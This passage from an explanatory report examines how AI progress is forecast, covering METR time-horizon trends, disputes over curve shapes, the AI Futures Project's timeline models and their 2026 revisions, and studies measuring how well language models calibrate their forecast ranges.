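| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times (3.1 to 4.8) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) |
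| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The first two intervals don't overlap, so using either one as a forecast ignores a choice that affects the result more than the uncertainty within the interval does. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, since the original suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023.

A good reason to prefer recent years is that, according to Epoch AI, several measures of AI capability sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. But a short period contains few record-setting models, so estimates of its doubling time are unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR put it at 109 days for the whole period since 2024,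 on the same suite.

A forecaster also has to decide how long the current rate will last. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which can't continue once the share is large.

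In the invented example, if progress slows to half speed after the first year, the 160-hour horizon arrives in 34 to 68 months. If progress doubles in speed instead, it arrives in 17 to 26 months. A single change of speed can therefore move most of the range outside the original 23 to 40 months, and no bootstrap of past data includes that possibility.

### Which curve to fit

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected the logistic curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown.

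In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that growth is exponential. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic curve) to 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's.

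That comparison is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it seems, because the sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two and Ge and colleagues tested both on the data they had used for fitting. They also measured errors on the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, predicting 4 minutes for a 2-minute horizon adds almost nothing to the total error, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

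A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the sigmoid implied a ceiling near three and a half hours. METR had measured Opus 4.5 above that in December 2025, and Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues prefer a more complex model, in which a language model's basic ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid and are multiplied together. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids first grows exponentially and then levels off after the last inflection point. Their fit to METR's data puts the inflection point of basic ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning ability in June 2026. In this model, exponential growth continues only if a new breakthrough arrives each time the gains from an old one run out. They say that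 continued exponential growth is also plausible and that their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR notes that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A reanalysis called *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. It estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, but this assumes exponential growth and so leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

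Other analysts expect growth faster than exponential. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks at β, the rate at which success falls with task length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and the post argues that with Claude Opus 4.5, the models' curve had become about as flat as the human one. If the curves keep flattening, the horizon relative to people could reach infinity at a finite date. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years, which is implausible as a measurement. The author says that the trend in β is noisy and that it probably makes more sense to extrapolate the horizon directly.

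### Errors in the yardstick

An exponential forecast also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need to do it, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was at the start of the flat stretch, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from models passing through this range.

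The logistic curve can also fit badly. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. The post argues against drawing conclusions about AGI timelines from just 14 samples.

Errors that affect all models alike change a forecast much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that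 would shift every forecast date by about five months.

However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR could have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the published data can't rule out. Mistakes in the analysis can also change the slope. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

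*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record that such forecasts rely on, covering 62 AI systems up to August 2026. For seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new suites, one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joins old and new scores into a single trend would mistake part of the effect of switching suites for faster progress. METR would need to measure about 31 systems on both suites to reliably detect a 10% distortion.

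Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample came from METR's programme. These 52 results share tasks and methods, so they can share errors. Agreement among forecasts that all use METR's data is therefore weak evidence for any of them.

### How earlier extrapolations did

Before time horizons, researchers usually extrapolated benchmark scores. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicts these scores. He fitted a trend to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on a large set of tasks and 18 points for single tasks. A range for one benchmark therefore needs to be about three times as wide as a range for an average of many. This is consistent with the large forecasting errors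 on single benchmarks in the Hypermind contest.

Owen's method is now difficult to apply to the best models. Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six extrapolation methods on 38 language models whose scores they already knew. They then used a two-step method, which predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date and its benchmark score from that rating, to forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified at the beginning of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was six percentage points lower, so the method did hardly better than the AI Digest's human forecasters. It was too optimistic on this benchmark, although Pimpale and colleagues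 had warned that it might be too conservative because it ignored gains from letting models compute for longer when answering.

Time horizons, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. In March 2025, METR first estimated that they were doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The range for the trend since 2019 was growth of 3.1 to 4.8 times a year, which gives a forecast of 3.1 to 4.8 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was above the forecast range.

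METR had also noted in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. That rate gives a range of 5 to 16 hours, which contains the result. But it came from only six data points, so a forecaster in March 2025 had stronger evidence for the slower trend, which turned out to be wrong.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with 20% and 80% quantiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best horizon at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median higher in case the recent, faster trend was the right one.

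In November, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models' horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon is at the upper end of Cotra's range and well above the median. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* had not yet begun.

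### Simulation models and Cotra's 2020 forecast

A simulation model breaks a forecast into several uncertain inputs. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value for each one, calculates when the milestone arrives and repeats this thousands of times. If 10% of the runs reach the milestone by 2027 and 90% by 2040, then 2027 to 2040 is the model's 80% range. The range reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not about anything that stays the same in every run, such as the equations.

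The best-known early example is a report that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The model had two sides:

- how much computation the training would need with the algorithms of 2020
- how much computation a developer could buy, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets

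Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra weighted several estimates based on comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, around 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, around 10^41. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, closing that gap of 17 factors of ten would take 34 years.

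The median forecast for transformative AI in Cotra's report was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Cotra moved the median to about 2040 in 2022. The report's range was still useful because it showed that most of the width came from the choice between biological comparisons, which hardware price trends could not settle.

### The AI Futures Project's models

The forecasting models published with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) were narrower and estimated when AI would automate coding at the leading company. One extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length that a superhuman coder would need, using probability distributions for the doubling time, the required length and the shape of the growth.

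The shape of the growth drew the most criticism. In some of the runs growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The time for all future doublings then adds up to a finite number:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In June 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a horizon that started at a few seconds would become infinite at the same time as one that started at 15 minutes. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended superexponential growth in principle. An AI that can do tasks of any length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point.

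That argument supports superexponential growth eventually, but it doesn't establish when that growth begins or how fast it is. Progress in 2025 fell short of the *AI 2027* curve. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the curve reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the whole scenario with events and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%. The first grading also gave 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, so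 the averaging method mattered as much as the new data.

At the turn of the year the group replaced its models with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the growth of "effective compute", or computing power multiplied by improvements in software. In the simulation, AI speeds up the research that produces those improvements. The Automated Coder milestone arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, which the group at first set using METR's horizon.

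### Why the medians moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's first median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo changed two inputs, lowering the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

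In a plain exponential extrapolation, the change in doubling time mattered more than the change in the required horizon. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, and counting a year as 2,000 working hours, reaching the requirement takes about 66 months with the old inputs and about 41 with the new ones. Changing only the doubling time shortens the time by 18 months, and changing only the requirement shortens it by 9. The full model gives earlier dates than either calculation because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

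Both inputs were judgements, and the required horizon was especially uncertain. The group conceded in its mid-2026 update that it wasn't clear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It therefore added two other ways to set the required level. One used AI company revenue, and the other, which the forecasters preferred, used "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

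For the uplift calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were twice as fast with AI, that the excess of this speedup over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speedup of 20 times. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested, it takes 15 months.

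The forecasters adjusted the model's ranges using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also added time for unknown mistakes in the model, as in 2025, when the model's median was December 2028 and Lifland's own was 2030. These adjustments are guesses, and they are the only part of the range that reflects doubt about the model's equations.

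### The November revision

On 5 November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the result as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

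Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.7). Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's from August, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The estimate was therefore outside the model's central 90% range less than three months after the forecast.

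The group now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would have reached this milestone roughly when it would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028. The milestone comes later than the Automated Coder, so dates for the two can't be plotted on one chart without adjustment.

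The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
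| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, but this is a spread of point estimates with no stated probability. Several of the methods assume the same recent acceleration, and some use Anthropic's own figures, so an error in one source would move several estimates in the same direction.

The first row also leaves out METR's uncertainty, because it keeps only runs that match 1.7. Applying the same 80% share to METR's interval gives accelerations of 1.4 to 2.4, and applying it to the alternative assumptions gives 1.1 to 2.5. An acceleration of 1.1 would give little reason to revise anything. Keeping runs across that whole span, weighted by how likely each value is, would give a wider range and probably a later median. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth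 up to November was then less steep than in most of the runs.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in real work. Naam compared the 80% horizons implied by METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The trend's horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110.

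A constant ratio of 33 would put real work only about 18 months behind the benchmark, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the current rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. If so, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, and the error from assuming the same doubling time grows with every doubling. However, the claim is based on about four months of data from one company.

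METR's results support part of the objection. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November suite included open-ended research tasks, such as designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do this kind of work well, and resampling tasks that a program can check does not show how long it will take AI to reach that level.

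## Ranges produced by language models

Unlike a trend or simulation model, a language model can produce a range from a question written in ordinary words, using its training data and any documents supplied with the question. Each forecast costs little, so researchers have collected thousands of these ranges, far more than human forecasters of AI progress have produced. The ranges are for quantities with known answers, and most are too narrow.

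### How to get a range from a language model

The most direct way to get a range from a language model is to ask for its bounds. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko give the model a probability, such as 90%, and ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound in given units. Some models add a range even when the user asks only for a forecast. For Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 answered about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can check the calibration of that range, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability.

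Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and take quantiles of the answers. With 200 answers, the tenth lowest and the tenth highest bound a range of roughly 90%. This range shows how much the answers vary between runs, but a mistake common to every run doesn't widen it. If every run starts from the same outdated benchmark record, 200 answers can cluster closely around a forecast that is too low.

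Researchers can also use a language model's token probabilities. The model writes text in tokens (words, parts of words or a few digits), and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. For questions whose answer is a power of ten, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for the exponent alone and took numbers from most to least probable until their total probability passed the target.

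Suppose the model gives 40% to the exponent 13, 30% to 12, 15% to 14, 10% to 11 and 5% to 15. For a 90% range, the method takes 13, 12, 14 and 11, whose probabilities add up to 95%, so the range runs from 10^11 to 10^14. Of the three companies whose models Epstein and colleagues tested this way, only OpenAI made enough token probabilities available. The method is also harder to use for an answer like 117.6, which takes several tokens.

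### Coverage on questions about the news

The questions in *QuantSightBench* come from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. Qin and Andriushchenko tested only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before answering.

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. If the ranges were well centred and the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 30% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's nearly twice as wide.

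These figures may make the models look better than they are, because some questions were nearly settled. One question was how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of an Air India flight that June, so the articles probably contained a number close to the final one. Coverage was about 86% on questions where the model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the drop to the questions being harder, since a model tends to keep searching when it hasn't found a clear answer.

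Coverage also fell as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale, but part of the pattern may come from grouping answers by a number that depends on the unit. For example, the silver market's supply deficit for 2025 counts as 117.6 because the question asks for millions of ounces, but it would be in the top group if the question asked for ounces.

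Sorting questions by their outcomes also makes any forecaster, even a calibrated one, look worse in the highest group, because unexpectedly high outcomes can move questions into it. Each group spans a factor of ten or more, so this probably explains only some of the fall.

Naming the confidence level made a clear difference:

| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named | Interval score, no level named | Interval score, 90% named |
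|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.7 | 7.0 |

The interval score here is on a log scale, and lower is better. A range with no stated confidence level isn't wrong if it covers only 68% of outcomes, because the model never gave a probability. But if users read such a range as near-certain, the outcome will fall outside it about a third of the time. In this comparison, asking models for 90% ranges raised coverage, but not to 90%.

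In a test of 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, three models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but their coverage fell further below the stated level each time. More reasoning before answering helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78% and was best at medium effort.

Wider ranges don't always cover more outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide but covered only 68% of outcomes, which gave it a poor interval score. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a better interval score.

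### Ranges that ignore the confidence level

Epstein and colleagues found more extreme overconfidence when they tested language models on *FermiEval*, a set of estimation questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). The models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average.

That result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI. The questions have fixed answers that a person could work out, so they test estimation. The main models were small and cheap ones, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, and all are old by now. But the way the ranges failed is informative. GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly depended on the confidence level when the prompt asked for bounds:

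| Stated level | Coverage when asked for bounds | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities gave much better coverage, but at the 90% level their interval score was worse, 33.3 against 27.9. The ranges were so wide that the extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed. At 95% and 99%, where the penalty for a miss is larger, the token method scored better.

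Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation that they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but, in each run, uses only a randomly placed slice of it. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range meant to leave out a share α covers

β × (1 − α)

of the outcomes. With β at 0.65, the 90%, 95% and 99% ranges would cover 58%, 62% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini's actual figures were 63%, 59% and 64%, and with 500 test questions chance moves each by about two points, so the fit is fairly good.

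The theory also suggests a correction that doesn't require knowing β. A forecaster can ask the model for a 90% range many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. If β is 0.65, the lower bounds would be spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full distribution, so their 5% quantile would be at the 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5% point, as intended. Averaging the lower bounds instead would give about the 21% point, which is much too high.

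The repair depends on the model's full distribution being right. If that distribution is centred too low, as human forecasts of AI benchmarks often were, the method finds the outer quantiles of a misplaced distribution.

### Upper quantiles that are too low

Real events happen only once, so Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked language models about simulated worlds that can be rerun. One was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow and fight. The researchers let the computer play eight games for 60 turns, then continued each from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. These runs give the true distribution of outcomes to compare with a model's quantiles.

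Twenty-four models read a report on each paused game and forecast quantities up to 150 turns ahead. Their ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile contained 22% to 77% of the replayed outcomes, depending on the model.

The forecasts tended to be too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time on average, instead of 25%. Lee and colleagues then gave 28 models historical records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962 and asked for forecasts from the start of each season. Twenty weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75% quantile 82.3% of the time, and the rate was above 25% for every model.

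Outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles 55.8% of the time, so these were in effect roughly 44% quantiles. For measles, they were in effect about 18% quantiles. The models' upper quantiles were therefore below the true median on average. The ranges needed to move up, and widening them equally in both directions would be an inefficient fix.

Both tests involve growth. Most quantities in FreeCiv grow strongly after turn 60, and measles cases start low in a season and then multiply. Measures of AI progress such as time horizons also grow by multiplying, so this weakness could well affect models' forecasts of them, although *ForecastBench-Sim* doesn't test that.

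Some of the models' error in FreeCiv comes from the test setup. The replays start from the complete game state, while the models were given only a written summary. A simple rule that added the typical change in the other games to the current value beat every model by a wide margin, but it used information about later turns that the models lacked. Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting.

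On yes/no questions, the same models gave too much probability to unlikely events. For events in FreeCiv that happened in about 2% of replays, the models' average probabilities ran from 13% to 34%. Lee and colleagues had picked these events because they were rare, so a forecaster with random errors would mostly err upwards. Still, it's odd that the same models' ranges leave too little room for unlikely values. As with the surveys of AI researchers, their answers may depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a quantity.

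### Correcting ranges with past errors

Someone with a record of a model's past ranges and their outcomes can use it to correct the next one. Conformal adjustment does this without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. Suppose a model has given nine 80% ranges for benchmark scores, in percent, and the results are in:

| Range | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 46 | −4 |
| 20 to 30 | 33 | 3 |
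| 60 to 70 | 68 | −2 |
| 10 to 16 | 21 | 5 |
| 55 to 65 | 60 | −5 |
| 30 to 42 | 50 | 8 |
| 70 to 80 | 79 | −1 |
| 25 to 35 | 36 | 1 |
| 45 to 55 | 57 | 2 |

Only four of the nine ranges contained the result. The error for each range is the distance from the result to the nearer bound, positive if the result fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside.

1. Sort the errors from lowest to highest: −5, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.
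2. Find the position k by multiplying the target coverage by the number of past cases plus one, and rounding up. Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 5.
3. Subtract that error from the next lower bound and add it to the next upper bound. If the model's next range is 50 to 60, the adjusted range is 45 to 65.

The method works because, if the tenth question is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten errors. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 5 and the adjusted range contains the result.

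The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine questions that the forecaster might have had. The adjusted ranges' actual coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A 95% range requires at least 19 past cases and a 99% range at least 99, because with fewer cases k is larger than the number of errors.

Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 questions for the adjustment and tested it on 500 others. Coverage was then very close to the stated levels for all three main models. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, where the original ranges were worst.

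All five misses in the table were above the range, so widening the lower end did not help. The forecaster could instead correct each end separately, allowing a 10% chance of a miss on each side. The upper bound would rise by 8 points and the lower bound by 5, so the next range would be 55 to 68, 13 points wide instead of 20. This method suits forecasts that are consistently too low, but it goes wrong faster if the bias disappears.

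### When progress speeds up

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling past and future cases would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. A record of errors on news questions may therefore be a poor guide to errors on AI benchmarks. Even a record of only AI forecasts does not meet this requirement if the pace of progress changes.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour, and a language model's forecasts assume that horizons double every seven months. Its central forecast for next year is 3.3 hours. That rate held in earlier years, and conformal adjustment gave 80% coverage with a factor of 1.5 either way, so the range is 2.2 to 4.9 hours. If the doubling time drops to four months, the horizon will be 8 hours. Every range built this way just before the change will be too low, so coverage for that year will be zero.

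A longer record of past errors slows the adjustment. If the forecasts keep assuming seven months and each new error is larger than all the old ones, the adjustment starts to widen the range properly after two misses from the fast period when the record holds nine errors from the slow period, and after 25 misses when it holds 100. The forecaster can drop old cases to react faster, but a short record gives a noisy correction.

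Online versions of the method adjust the ranges as outcomes arrive. A common rule for 80% ranges widens the next range by four small steps when an outcome falls outside the current one and narrows it by one step when the outcome falls inside, so the changes cancel when one range in five misses. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses an online method to bring the long-run share of hits close to the target. That goal is weaker than 80% coverage for each forecast. If the first 100 ranges all contain the outcome and only 60 of the next 100 do, the average is 80%, but the ranges were too wide at first and then too narrow.

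*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) reports coverage both over the whole period and in rolling windows of 100 forecasts, and penalises windows whose coverage differs from the target. A forecaster with one AI question a year would need 100 years to fill one window, so people who forecast AI have to use many questions that resolve sooner, whose errors tend to be correlated.

### Models' forecasts of AI results

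In several studies, researchers have asked language models to predict how AI systems or AI experiments will perform. The three described here collected only single-number predictions, so they measure the size of the models' errors but not their coverage.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a benchmark, with its name removed, and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always answering with the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. In a small comparison, GPT-5 also did better than seven doctoral students on the same questions. The students' average error was 19.6 points over 140 predictions.

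If GPT-5's errors follow a bell curve, its average error implies an 80% range of about 24 points either side of its answer, so a prediction of 60 means 36 to 84. This range has the same width for every benchmark, whereas a model that recognised hard cases could give narrower ranges for the easy ones. These tests also concern how hard a task is for two older models, which is a different problem from forecasting how good future models will be.

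In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what share of the benchmark the system would get right. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the real differences between systems. Nearly all of the information came from the name. Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order with the name alone and 82.0% with the full description.

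Shan and colleagues express the accuracy as the number of the system's own graded answers that would be equally informative. That number was four on one set of cases, with a 90% interval of 0 to 10, and eight on another. If a system's true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from four answers is typically off by about 17 percentage points.

The researchers also turned Claude's single number into a distribution by giving it the weight of four answers, which real answers gradually outweigh. Before any real answers are added, an estimate of 50% gives an 80% range of about 20% to 80%. They chose that width, and it doesn't depend on how well Claude knows the system.

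The estimates are least useful for new systems and benchmarks, which matter most in forecasting progress. They add little there to the assumption that newer systems do better. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, Claude, given no sample questions, ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, and the difference could be chance.

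In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine learning programs, then had five models predict the score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best, explaining 49% of the variation in results. Fable 5.1 explained 41%, GPT-6 Astra 38%, and two open-weight models less than 20%. The models were better at predicting whether a change would raise or lower the score, getting it right 69% to 82% of the time.

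Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of two standard deviations corresponded to a predicted change of about 1.2. Their conclusion is accurate for the ideas that turned out to matter, but any imperfect forecaster shows this pattern, because nobody can foresee all of the luck in an extreme result.

A person using the forecast needs to know the actual change to expect after a given prediction. The slopes of the two fitted lines multiply to the share of variation explained, so the slope for predicting the actual change from the forecast is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations. In that sense its predictions are slightly too extreme. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

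A point forecast also doesn't show how often ideas with good predictions fail. With 51% of the variation unexplained and normally distributed errors, the 80% range around that average of 0.8 runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. A researcher choosing which experiments to run would want to know that the predicted improvement could easily turn out to be nothing.

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than any model in *QuantSightBench*. Nobody appears to have published coverage figures for these three models' ranges on real events, or for any model's ranges on AI progress. In *QuantSightBench*, newer models generally covered more outcomes than older ones from the same company, so current models are probably somewhat better calibrated than the 79.1% record suggests.

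### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests in which forecasting bots answer live questions. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals assigned to the actual outcome, so on numerical questions it rewards distributions that are well placed and suitably wide.

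In the second quarter of 2025, the team of top bots scored 23.2 points per question below the professionals on numerical questions. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the bots were 3.47 points ahead on these but still slightly behind on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The spring numerical result is based on only 21 questions, and Metaculus advises against giving it much weight.

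*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 1.25 points in spring and 0.26 in summer across all question types. Neither lead was statistically significant. Individual bots did worse than the team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

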